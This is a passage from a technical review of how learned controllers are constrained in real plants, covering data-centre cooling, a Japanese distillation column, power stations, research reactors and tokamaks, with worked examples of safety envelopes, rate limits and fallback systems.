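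The AI issued 12 commands every five minutes. Luo and colleagues published the permitted ranges for one of the plants:

| Command | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoint of each of three chillers | 4.4 to 11.1 °C |
| Chillers running on their compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Chillers in free cooling, which uses cold outside air | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature setpoint in free cooling | 5.6 to 11.1 °C |
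| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower temperature setpoint | 4.4 to 37.8 °C |
| Condenser water flow | about 160 to 1,230 m³ per hour |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled water pressure difference | 86 to 138 kPa |
| Chilled water pumps running | 1 to 3 |

Each continuous command also had a maximum step size, which the paper does not give. The one time limit it gives is that a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The AI's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not show whether the remaining chillers would be enough for the next two hours. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to set the number of running chillers.

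Ranges on single commands leave gaps. The ones in the table would, for example, allow no chillers to run in either mode on a hot day. Trane, the building managers and the researchers drew up 59 constraints on the commands and another 24 on measured quantities such as water temperature. At each step the program did the following:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of commands that met all 59 command constraints.
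2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 measured quantities for each combination.
3. The program discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation, a measure of how far the networks disagreed, went past a limit.
4. It usually sent the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of steps it tried a promising but less certain one.

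If the water must be no warmer than 7.2 °C and the networks predict 6.8 °C on average, the combination passes with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and fails with one of 0.5 °C.

The researchers retrained the networks every day. The 59 command constraints held for every new version because they did not depend on the networks, but the other 24 held only to the extent that the networks' predictions that day were accurate.

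Trane's conventional controller ran the plant by default. It took over again if the AI exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command, and Trane then had to switch the AI back on by hand.

Each trial lasted three months, with the AI and the conventional controller running on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and load, energy use was about 9% lower under the AI at the university and 13% lower at the other site. This is much stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, especially since the engineers had improved the conventional controller before the trial. The AI kept measured quantities within their limits about as often as the conventional controller did, but neither always did so.

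*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own algorithm similar to the one used there. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. Some newer proposals are deliberately cautious. For example, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) would make only small, auditable changes to the cooling plant of the American supercomputer Frontier.

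### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A learned controller had more direct authority at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and belonged to JSR before the business became ENEOS Materials. Operators had to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. PID loops and advanced process control had not been able to do this.

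Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning program on a simulator of the column. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and, when they accepted one, typed it into the control system. The program then controlled both valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, it ran throughout without a manual takeover, and all the product met specification.

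An improved version started in April 2022, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its official adoption after almost a year of testing. During the test, outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C and steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. No conventional controller ran the column for comparison, so the benefit of learning cannot be separated from the benefit of automating the valves.

Rule-based limits confined the AI's commands, but the companies have not published the limits' values, who set them or how often the AI acted. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say that the AI keeps the column level within 5% of its target, and they hope to reach 2%. The 5% figure is a measure of the column level, not a limit on how far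 or how fast the valves may move.

The controller is still in use. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk, but the statement comes from the plant's owner and describes routine production. This is the longest record among the cases here, but four years without a dangerous failure only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.75 dangerous failures a year.

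### Advice for coal-fired boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI system for improving combustion at four Chinese coal-fired power stations. The researchers merged about 100 control variables, including coal feed and air valves, into 30 to 50 commands. The system only recommended settings, which operators read on a screen and applied themselves.

The researchers trained the AI on one to two years of plant readings taken every 20 to 30 seconds. They did not publish permitted ranges or rates of change for its commands. During training, the AI received a penalty when load, pressure or temperature broke a limit, and it had to keep the weighted total of expected penalties below a threshold. A short but serious violation can pass this test if the other penalties are low enough. The firm limits therefore came from the operators' judgement and whatever the plant's own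 control system enforced. If the AI failed, the operators carried on without its advice.

The tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours each. At three different loads at the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency peaked at 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% above its level at the start of each test. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percent at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The tests included no parallel run to show what the operators would have achieved alone.

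All four stations accepted the system, and the researchers planned to retrain it every few months as the equipment wore. Their results do not show whether the gains lasted or how often operators rejected the advice.

### Process and power plants in 2025 and 2026

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, some of whom work at Shell, write in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) that reinforcement learning remains rare in working chemical and power plants. Much of the research keeps a conventional controller between the AI and the valves. Bloor and colleagues describe learned programs that tune PID loops, and a two-level design in which the AI sets an economical schedule while a predictive controller below it enforces the limits.

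Learned controllers have come closer to direct control in gas turbines. Modern turbines mix fuel and air before burning them, which lowers nitrogen oxide emissions but can cause damaging pressure pulses. A small pilot flame steadies the combustion but produces more nitrogen oxides, so the best setting uses as little pilot fuel as stability allows. In 2018, *Autonomous tuning and firing temperature control* described using reinforcement learning to make this trade-off continuously. Siemens Energy now offers a similar product, *GT Auto Tuner*, which adjusts the combustion valves and, according to the company, cuts nitrogen oxides by about 10%.

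Dubai's electricity and water utility, DEWA, developed a gas turbine controller with Siemens Energy. Its report, *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026), is the largest recent one from an operator and covers 14 turbines at the Jebel Ali power and desalination complex. DEWA credits the controller with 28.9 megawatts of extra capacity, about 2 megawatts per turbine, and says part of this gain is recovered output that had been lost to wear.

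DEWA describes the system as real-time autonomous control, but one of its executives also presented it as support for operators' decisions. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy to upgrade Jebel Ali power plant* had earlier described it as giving operators an overview and an assessment of different scenarios. These accounts leave it unclear how much authority the AI has, and DEWA's announcement does not specify which commands the AI can issue, their permitted ranges and rates of change, or the fallback. Without the temperature limits in particular, outsiders cannot tell whether the extra output comes from better tuning or from running worn parts hotter.

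A second AI system at the same site controls whole generating blocks in closed loop. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA and Siemens Energy Launch Phase Two of AI Plant Intelligent Controller* reports a 2.2% improvement in efficiency and fuel savings from the first phase, and an agreement in autumn 2025 to extend the system to two more blocks. It does not give the controller's limits either.

Boilers have closed-loop optimisers too. Turbomachinery Magazine (2024) reported that the Jeffrey Energy Center, an American coal plant, had installed them on two of its three units to manage combustion, steam temperature and soot removal.

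Suppliers describe the same few protections without giving numbers. RLCore's *Safety Guardrails*, for instance, lists setpoint ranges, a maximum change per step, alarms and an off switch, but names no plant and gives no values.

Language-model agents also wrote setpoints to real equipment in Joo and Kim's trials at the Korean test plant, whereas Rosenthal's distillation column was simulated. Emerson, a supplier, describes in *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* a product in which the AI only analyzes and recommends, while conventional logic keeps control. This is one company's product, and plants may differ in what they allow.

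### Correcting a controller trained on old records

Plant owners can train an AI controller on past records instead of letting it experiment on the plant. The controller may then propose bad commands in states the records hardly cover. Durkin and colleagues tested a way to correct such commands just before they reach the plant.

The simulated reactor makes a polymer in a reaction that releases heat. Every 30 minutes the AI could change the coolant temperature and the feed rate of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The feed rate had to stay between 0 and 2.5 kilograms per hour and the coolant between 300 and 350 kelvin (the paper's parameter list gives the upper limit as 355). The size of each change was also limited, but on a scale from −1 to +1 rather than in physical units.

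Aggressively tuned conventional controllers could cause a runaway reaction even with their commands limited to these ranges. The target temperatures were 350 and 355 kelvin, and the reaction could run away at about 365.

To correct a command, a neural network first estimates its cost c in the present state of the reactor. The program then moves the command a (a vector with one entry for each of the two changes) a small step downhill:

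a_new = a − η × ∇c

Here ∇c is the slope of the cost with respect to the command, and η sets the step size. The researchers built the network so that its cost curve is always bowl-shaped in the command, and therefore following the slope down cannot end at a minimum that isn't the lowest. The network's average prediction error was 2.20, against 0.47 for an ordinary network, but it gave better control because its slopes were more reliable.

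The researchers scored each controller from 0, for the worst run in the training records, to 100, for the best. The figures are averages over three tasks:

| Controller | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the records | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Learns from the records which commands worked best | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak controller but barely changed the strong one. During start-up, the strong controller's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1. An owner most concerned about rare bad runs might accept the lower average.

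Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer, but unlike a safety filter, it reduces the distance from the target temperature and polymer concentration rather than the risk of crossing a limit. It can therefore change a safe command and is not guaranteed to stop an unsafe one. With the imitating controller, it made the reactor respond faster, with more overshoot and an initiator feed closer to its upper limit. Clipping the corrected command to its range is optional in the published algorithm but would need to be compulsory in a real plant.

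### How wide the envelope should be

Operators tend to start with a narrow envelope and widen it as they come to trust the AI. Phaidra, an AI cooling-control company that Jim Gao co-founded after his work at Google, recommends this too. In its *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), the setpoint limits stay well inside the range promised to the data centre's customer for the first few months, then loosen if control has been stable.

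The same article argues for widening the AI's range, saying that the AI soon starts to test the edges because the most efficient strategies are usually there. Phaidra wrote the article as the diary of a fictional operator, so its reported energy savings are not evidence.

Experience at Yokkaichi supports a gradual start. During the 35-day test, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. A narrow envelope limits the size of such unexpected moves while people learn which are harmless.

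How much energy saving is lost to a narrow envelope depends on where the best command lies. Colder condenser water makes the cooling towers use more energy and the chillers less, so total energy use is lowest at an intermediate temperature and changes little near it. Warmer chilled water, by contrast, keeps saving energy until the building becomes uncomfortable, so the best setpoint is at that limit.

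Suppose a plant uses 500 kilowatts at its best settings. It uses 2d² kilowatts more when the condenser temperature is d degrees from its best value, and 10 kilowatts more for each degree that the chilled water is colder than necessary.

| Distance between the envelope and the best setting | Extra power, condenser water | Extra power, chilled water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2 kW (0.4%) | 10 kW (2%) |
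| 2 °C | 8 kW (1.6%) | 20 kW (4%) |
| 4 °C | 32 kW (6.4%) | 40 kW (8%) |

A cautious margin of one degree therefore reduces performance very little for the first command but a lot for the second. An owner can start with narrow limits on both and widen the second first, if the hazard allows it.

Luo and colleagues reported that their AI pushed the chilled water towards its upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). At times a chiller's sensor read 2 °F too high, so the AI set that chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F in the shared pipe. Limiting the chiller's setpoint to 45 °F would have wasted energy without protecting anyone. But once a technician recalibrated the sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F would have made the water too warm, even though the setpoint was still well inside its permitted range.

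Some of the limits were too tight. In some steps, the 59 command constraints and the other limits together ruled out every command. In other steps, the conventional controller took actions that the AI would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. The researchers and Trane relaxed the limits in both cases.

A narrow envelope can also slow learning. Trane's conventional controller had kept many commands almost constant, and networks trained on its records learned to ignore those commands. The researchers got better results from the AI's more varied data, although they had only about a tenth as much. An AI confined to tiny changes might produce records as uninformative as those from Trane's controller.

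No one measured how much a tighter envelope reduces savings in these deployments. Google accepted smaller savings for safety but did not estimate the difference. Gamble and Gao attribute the later improvement to more data, not wider limits. Savings in the commercial buildings also grew over time, but the researchers had no time to separate the effects of software fixes, the AI's learning and increasingly favourable weather. The AI saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran near capacity and left it fewer choices. This is consistent with the argument for wider limits, but weather and load could also have affected the savings in other ways.

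Zhan and colleagues came closest to testing directly how wide an envelope should be, using a simulated running robot. They varied how strictly a filter discarded uncertain simulated experience during training. The looser filter gave better results when the training data were varied, and the stricter one when they were not. Because the filter limited what the program learned from rather than what it could command, the result only suggests that an envelope should widen as the AI's data become more varied.

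An owner could measure how much a narrow envelope reduces savings by alternating it with a wide one from day to day, as Luo and colleagues did with their two controllers. The difference would probably be smaller than the 9% to 13% they were looking for. If it were a third as large, the test would need about nine times as many days for the same relative precision, or more than two years instead of three months, and the equipment would change during that time.

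An easier way to find which limit to review first is to have the program also score forbidden commands, without sending them, and record how much energy it predicts the best one would have saved. These predictions are least reliable far outside the envelope, where the networks have no data, so the owner would have to widen the limit in small steps and compare the actual and predicted savings after each one.

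## Learned controllers at reactors and fusion machines, 2022 to 2026

Learned controllers have had much less authority over nuclear reactors than over chillers or distillation columns. Most of the research uses simulated plants. In a live test in July 2026, the AI could move one small extra rod but not the reactor's own control rods. Fusion researchers have given AI more direct control, partly because losing control of a plasma usually just ends the experiment.

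### Load following with a limit on probability

Dave and colleagues tested their reference governor on a simulated salt-cooled reactor at Argonne. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained a controller on the same reactor design. The controller chose the reactor's power setpoint, and three PID loops carried it out. Its task was load following (changing a plant's output to match demand), with power reductions of up to 50%. As in the earlier test, the second salt loop had a minimum inlet temperature and a maximum outlet temperature.

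The researchers wanted both limits to hold throughout a run with high probability:

P(no limit is broken at any step) ≥ 1 − Kδ

K is the number of limits, here two, and δ is the accepted risk for each. Training a program on this condition directly is hard because a run either breaks a limit or does not, so there is no slope to follow. Sun and colleagues therefore used a stricter condition, in which the expected number of steps outside each limit may not exceed δ. If runs contain 0.01 such steps on average, at most one run in 100 can contain any.

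During training, the program received this score at each step:

score = −(demand − power)² − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

C₁ is 1 if the step breaks the minimum temperature and 0 otherwise, and C₂ works the same way for the maximum. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalty for a violation. Suppose that obeying a limit would leave the power 0.5 units away from demand, for a penalty of 0.25 per step. Breaking the limit then carries a smaller penalty than obeying it if the weight is 0.1, but a larger one if the weight is 0.4.

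The program also learned the weights. Both started at zero, so the controller first learned to follow demand regardless of temperature. Each weight then rose while the controller broke the corresponding limit too often, and never fell.

Argonne's full plant simulation takes days to compute one manoeuvre, so the researchers trained the controller on a simplified model. After 21,600 training runs they tested it on 30 new ones, and compared it with controllers that had fixed weights:

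| Penalty weight | Share of time outside a limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |
| Learned, using a network with memory | 8.0% |

Learning the weights saved the researchers from searching for good values, but a well-chosen fixed weight performed nearly as well. The type of network mattered more. The network with a memory of earlier steps gave smoother commands than the one without, but it reacted more slowly when the limits changed and spent about fifty times as long outside them.

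### Why a small probability is weaker than a hard limit

With a violation rate of 0.15% and 2,250 steps in each run, the controller spent an average of 3.4 steps per run outside a limit. The condition on the expected number of violations gives a useful guarantee only if that number is well below one. An average of 3.4 could mean that every run had a few brief violations, or that one run in thirty had about a hundred and the others had none.

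A plant that changes its output twice a day and accepts a 1% risk of breaking a limit each time should expect about seven violations a year. The estimated risk also depends on the mix of demands in the simulation. If one rare pattern of demand breaks a limit every time, the average risk can still be low, but violations will become more frequent if that pattern becomes common in operation.

This study also penalized a violation of a hundredth of a degree as much as one of twenty degrees, so once a violation was unavoidable, the penalty did not directly discourage a larger one. This may be acceptable for limits that protect against gradual wear, as these did, but not for a temperature at which a pipe could burst. A rule that clips the commands limits them at every step, whatever the demand, but it cannot guarantee that the temperature stays within its limit either.

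The researchers then tested the controller on Argonne's full simulation, limiting how much its command could change per step. The controller followed demand well until the inlet temperature approached its minimum. Its commands then began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant. Sun and colleagues suspect that the simplified model caused this. They had built it from smooth power changes, so it did not capture how sharply a reactor responds to a sudden change in reactivity.

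The rate limit may have contributed too, because the researchers added it only after training.

### A governor that corrects the AI's power target

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) put a reference governor between a learned controller and a simulated 280-megawatt reactor of a similar type. A digital twin is a computer model that is kept up to date with measurements from a real plant. This reactor has not been built yet, so they used Argonne's detailed simulation in place of the plant.

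| Layer | What it decides | How often | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Power for each hour of the coming month, and when to service the two pumps | Monthly | Minimum pump health |
| Reference governor | Whether to change the power target | Hourly | Minimum flow in each salt loop, and a maximum of 617 °C at the heat exchanger's secondary outlet |
| PID loops | Rod position and pump power | Continuously | Rod speed of about 0.3 mm per second, equivalent to 5% of full power per minute |

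The plant's design also restricted it to between 50% and 100% of full power. Even if the learned controller commanded half power one hour and full power the next, the rods would take at least ten minutes to make the change.

In one demonstration, the requested power would have taken the outlet temperature above its maximum. The governor adjusted the target, and its model predicted that the temperature would stay within the limit. In the detailed simulation, the temperature still exceeded the limit because the model slightly underestimated how far it would swing while the power was changing. A safety margin at least as large as the model's largest error during power changes would have prevented this. A margin based on the average error could be too small, since the model was least accurate during those changes.

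Lim and colleagues also used measurements to correct the model as the simulated plant ran. Hourly measurements kept its error in reactor power below 1% over the first day. Measuring about every four minutes made it more accurate during later power changes, although one correction at first made an oscillation worse. The measurements covered only reactor power, and a model can predict power well but still be wrong about a temperature, so the corrections would not necessarily have prevented the violation.

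### The PUR-1 experiment

PUR-1 is a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, used mainly for teaching and research. Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* described it as a 12-kilowatt reactor that ran at 1 kilowatt. In 2019 it became the first reactor in the United States with a licence for fully digital controls.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) describes an experiment that linked the laboratory's computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia in real time. Researchers from the laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue first adjusted the reactor's power with an automatic digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous.

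The system sent commands to an auxiliary rod to even out small fluctuations in power. Nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand, and the reactor's safety systems could still override the learned controller. The announcement gives no figures for how steady the power was, so it does not show whether the controller did better than the ordinary control loop.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the auxiliary rod as a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium arm. The rod changes the reactivity slightly by displacing water in the reactor pool. Its motor and controller are separate from the reactor's control system. Measurements leave that system through a one-way link, and commands from the digital twin can reach only the rod.

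The Purdue group has also built limits into its software. One of its controllers plans the rod's movements within limits on the reactor's power, how fast that power changes and the reactivity added. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, outlines another design, in which fixed rules narrow the list of possible actions and a neural network forecasts the result of each one. The program rules out any action that would break a safety limit, then chooses the best remaining one. The announcement does not specify which software limits applied in July.

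### How a weak rod limits the harm

The published accounts do not give the rod's speed or the range of power that the AI could request. Theos and colleagues measured the rod's worth and published it as a curve, but did not state the total in the text. The total worth is the most important of these three numbers because it limits how much reactivity a single rod movement can add, regardless of the rod's speed or the power requested.

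Theos and colleagues also calculated delayed-neutron data for PUR-1, where one dollar of reactivity is about 753 pcm. These data are enough to calculate what rods of different worths could do to a reactor at steady power. The worths in the table are examples, not measurements of the actual rod.

| Reactivity the rod adds | Immediate rise in power | Time for power to double after that |
|---|---|---|
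| 10 pcm | 1% | 9 minutes |
| 50 pcm | 7% | 1.5 minutes |
| 100 pcm | 15% | 38 seconds |
| 300 pcm | 66% | 6 seconds |

These figures assume that nothing counteracts the rise. With a worth of 50 pcm, the operators would have time to notice a bad command and cancel it with the ordinary rods, but with 300 pcm they would have to rely on the automatic safety system.

A weak rod also makes it practical to control the reactor from another state, because power grows more slowly while signals are in transit. After the immediate rise, power grows by less than 1% per second with 50 pcm of added reactivity, compared with about 13% per second with 300 pcm. Theos and colleagues measured an average of 0.39 seconds to encrypt, send and decrypt up to 2,000 signals, and they want the whole cycle to take less than a second.

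This protection would disappear if the AI also controlled the main rods. The reactor would then need the kind of rod withdrawal analysis that power reactors have, with a fault in the AI as one of the starting events.

### What a small reactor cannot show

A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, roughly 250,000 times PUR-1's 12 kilowatts. Theos and colleagues checked their model against an earlier experiment in which the water near the top of PUR-1's pool warmed by only about 0.2 °C per hour.

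Many of the limits at a power station therefore have no equivalent at PUR-1. Its walls are not under large thermal stress, its water does not boil, and it makes too little xenon to affect its control much. The oscillations at LaSalle-2 depended on boiling, and the Chernobyl accident depended on both xenon and steam. A controller could run PUR-1 perfectly for years without meeting any of these effects.

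The reactor is more useful for testing communications, instruments and models. The auxiliary rod's ultrasonic position sensor gave noisy and occasionally false readings because of reflections from nearby objects, so the researchers had to move the sensor and smooth its signal. Simulations often omit such faults. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned controllers had smaller errors than a PID controller when the power readings contained random noise. But that noise followed a bell curve, which rarely produces the large, sudden errors that a reflection can cause.

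Over a full cycle from start-up to shutdown, the digital twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to possible errors in the rod-worth curves and to errors that build up from one model to the next. If a safety filter used these predictions to enforce a 110% power limit, an error of that size would use up almost the entire margin above full power.

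In March 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) listed proposed tests for ACORN, a related control system that it was also preparing to use at PUR-1. In one harder test, the system would have to detect an unplanned change in reactivity, gradual or sudden, and return the reactor to normal.

### AI control of fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for fusion. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a learned controller had shaped plasmas in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne by commanding its magnetic coils directly.

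DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego, now has a common framework for experiments of this kind. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, call it PACMAN, short for "Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning". It works in four stages:

1. The input stage collects measurements and checks them for errors, such as an impossible temperature or a reading that is too old.
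2. The model stage runs the learned models, for example to estimate how likely an instability is.
3. The controller stage turns the results into commands. If a controller's inputs contain an error, it issues no command.
4. The output stage checks for conflicts between controllers and applies a final minimum and maximum to each command.

If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, the output stage sends neither and alerts the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive, and suggest that a later version could let one controller set a base level and another add a small correction. They also warn that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad command. One solution they propose is a planned shutdown of the plasma when a controller cannot act.

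The final limits cover gas valves, heating power, the angles of the mirrors that aim the microwaves, and the currents in some of the magnetic coils. Lower-level control programs also contain many of these limits, so a mistake in PACMAN would not necessarily remove them.

Rothstein and colleagues describe five experiments:

| Purpose | What the learned part does | What the system commands | Cycle time |
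|---|---|---|---|
| Control plasma pressure and create an insulating layer inside the plasma | Chooses the commands | Particle-beam and microwave power | 50 ms |
| Prevent tearing modes, which disrupt the magnetic field's structure | Estimates the risk of one | Aim of the microwaves | Under 10 ms |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Estimates the risk of one | Nothing directly, since a separate program decides what to do | 2 ms |
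| Suppress Alfvén waves, which fast particles can drive | Detects the waves | Particle-beam power | About 5 ms |
| Control the plasma's density and rotation from centre to edge | Simplifies the plasma's state for a predictive controller | Beam power and torque, microwave power and gas | 20 ms |

The learned programs had very different amounts of authority, and only the one in the pressure experiment chose the commands itself. In the tearing-mode experiment, a fixed rule redirected one microwave source when the estimated risk passed 10% and a second when it passed 20%. The system also smoothed the estimate so a single bad reading would have little effect.

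PACMAN's final limits restrict the range of a command but not its rate of change. Rothstein and colleagues mention a rate limit in only one of the five experiments, on the beam power used to suppress Alfvén waves. In the other four, a command could in principle jump from its minimum to its maximum in one cycle unless the controller, a lower-level program or the equipment slowed it down.

A controller with a 20-millisecond cycle makes 50 decisions a second, so no operator can approve each one. People have to choose the limits before the plasma starts. Some instabilities are too fast even for PACMAN. A vertically stretched plasma, for instance, can drift into the wall within milliseconds. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that, in more than ten discharges of the Chinese machine, a learned controller held the plasma's vertical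 position steady for as long as it was in control.

These are research machines whose plasmas usually last for seconds, and their staff can check results and change settings between discharges. A fusion power station would have to run for much longer, while its walls wore and its sensors drifted. The experiments show that learned controllers can act fast enough under fixed limits, but they don't show that the same limits would remain suitable for months.

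### The US rule on refusing demands

When a power station follows demand, something has to decide whether each requested change is safe. US rules already allow a machine to do this. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* contains 10 CFR 53.740(f), which belongs to Part 53, a new licensing route for commercial reactors. A plant may follow load if at least one of the following can immediately refuse demands that "could challenge the safe operation of the plant" or that the condition of its equipment rules out:

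- an automatic protection system with more cautious thresholds than those the plant otherwise relies on for protection
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

If the safety analysis relies on a trip at 118% power, for example, the protection system in the first option might act at 105%.

The same paragraph also waives a supervision rule during load following. Normally, a licensed person must monitor the plant while anyone uses equipment, other than the controls, that could affect the reactor's power.

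The paragraph does not mention AI or require the system that refuses demands to be separate from the one that follows them. In simulation, Sun and colleagues' learned controller refused demands when it stopped reducing power to protect a temperature limit, and Lim and colleagues' governor did so too. Either could fit the words "automated control system", but an owner would still have to convince the NRC that it was safe.

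Regulators' statements on AI are more general. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI set out a scale of autonomy, from software that gives people insights to machines that decide without human intervention. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper with non-binding guidance on developing AI for nuclear uses. Under this guidance, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people.

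Either an operator or an automated system can satisfy the load-following rule. Under the joint paper's approach, however, an AI that alone decided which demands to refuse would score high on autonomy. The severity of its failure would depend on whether an independent protection system could still shut the reactor down in time.

### Should an automated system be the one that refuses?

The best argument for automation is that some dangerous demands look harmless at first. Dave and colleagues' governor, for example, had to act well before the temperature reached its limit, and an operator without a computer would struggle to judge when to act. A program also applies the same criterion at any hour, even when the grid is short of power and the people running it are pressing for more.

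Speed matters less at a large plant. Reducing power from full to half at 5% of full power per minute takes ten minutes, so an operator who knows about a problem often has time to intervene.

Unnecessary refusals are also fairly cheap. If the control system at a 300-megawatt plant refuses to raise output by 15 megawatts for an hour, the plant loses $750 in sales at $50 per megawatt-hour. A trip that stops the whole plant for a day costs $360,000, so a system that prevents one such trip could make 480 unnecessary refusals before it cost more than it saved.

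But an automated system can also fail to block a change when it should, as Lim and colleagues' governor did when its model was slightly wrong. Blocking a change can be dangerous too. If a fault cuts a plant off from most of its customers, the plant has to reduce power quickly, and a program that blocks the reduction would probably cause a trip. If many plants used the same software, it might block all of them from raising their output during the same shortage, and the grid could lose reserve that its operators were counting on.

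These objections are strongest when the learned controller that follows demand is also the only system that can reject it, because a single error could then cause both functions to fail. A separate conventional program with its own sensors and fixed limits would avoid much of this problem. It could also show the operator which limit it predicts the plant will reach and when, so that the operator can reject a demand the program should have rejected or override a rejection that makes matters worse.

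## When the plant changes and the limit does not, 2019 to 2026

A separate program with fixed limits protects a plant only while the numbers used to set those limits are correct. In the tank example, the level rises by K = 0.02% per second for each percent that the inlet valve is open too far, the valve may move at up to R = 0.28% per second, and the excess flow stops after τ = 60 seconds. A faulty controller can then raise the level by ½KRτ², or about 10%, which uses up the whole margin.

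Now suppose the gain K and the response time τ each grow by half, and nobody changes R:

| What has changed | Rise in level | Rate limit that would keep the rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.28% per second |
| Gain up by half | 15% | 0.19% per second |
| Response time up by half | 23% | 0.12% per second |
| Both up by half | 34% | 0.08% per second |

The rise more than triples, although no command breaks its limit. The limiter clips the same commands as before, so its log looks normal. Even if both quantities grow by 10%, the level rises by more than 13%.

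The 8.3% cap on the valve's offset holds up better here too. After both changes, the level rises by 22% instead of 34%.

### What changes in a plant

Gain can rise without any fault. In an equal-percentage valve, a common type, each extra percent of opening increases the flow by a fixed proportion, often about 4%. If higher production moves such a valve from 50% to 60% open, both the flow and the effect of each further percent of opening grow by about half.

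Fouling often has the opposite effect. If deposits in the heat exchanger of the first reactor example reduce the cooling from 10 to 8 kilowatts for each percent of valve opening, the maximum cooling the envelope allows falls from 700 to 560 kilowatts. The reaction normally releases 500 kilowatts, so the spare cooling shrinks from 200 kilowatts to 60. In steady operation the temperature stays on target, and the only sign of the loss is that the valve sits at about 62% open instead of 50%.

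A new feedstock can release more heat when it reacts and can also make instruments read incorrectly. Many gauges calculate the level in a tank from the pressure at the bottom, which depends on the liquid's density. If the new liquid is 10% less dense and nobody recalibrates the gauge, it will read 81% when the tank is 90% full. That 9-point error alone is almost as large as the tank's 10% margin.

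Sensors can become slow as well as wrong. A temperature probe thickly coated with deposits might respond to changes with a time constant of 90 seconds. If the temperature rises by 4 °C per minute, the reading lags by 6 °C. In the example with nested temperature limits, the trip was set to stop the worst upset at 180 °C, but with this probe the temperature would reach 186 °C.

Valves slow down as parts wear, seals tighten or the air supply that drives them weakens. A shut-off valve may stand still for months between tests, so nobody sees it slowing down. If the tank's response time grows from 60 to 75 seconds, the level rises by 16% instead of 10%.

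A limit that is sensible in normal operation can be harmful during start-up. Suppose the tank's inlet valve has a permitted range of 20% to 70%, as in the clipping example, and the outlet is still shut. The valve would have to close fully to hold the level steady, but the limit keeps it at least 20% open. The level rises by 0.4% per second and uses up the margin in 25 seconds. Cleaning, running with one pump out of service and restarting after a trip can break assumptions in similar ways, and they leave few records to learn from.

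Several controllers can each obey their own limit and still cause too large a change together. If two inlet valves have separate controllers, each limited to 0.28% per second, a fault in both raises the level by 20%. Independent faults rarely coincide, but two controllers that run the same software or read the same broken gauge can easily fail together. The engineer then has to split a single allowance between them, at 0.14% per second each. Thousands of separately owned machines on a power grid similarly share one allowance.

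### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

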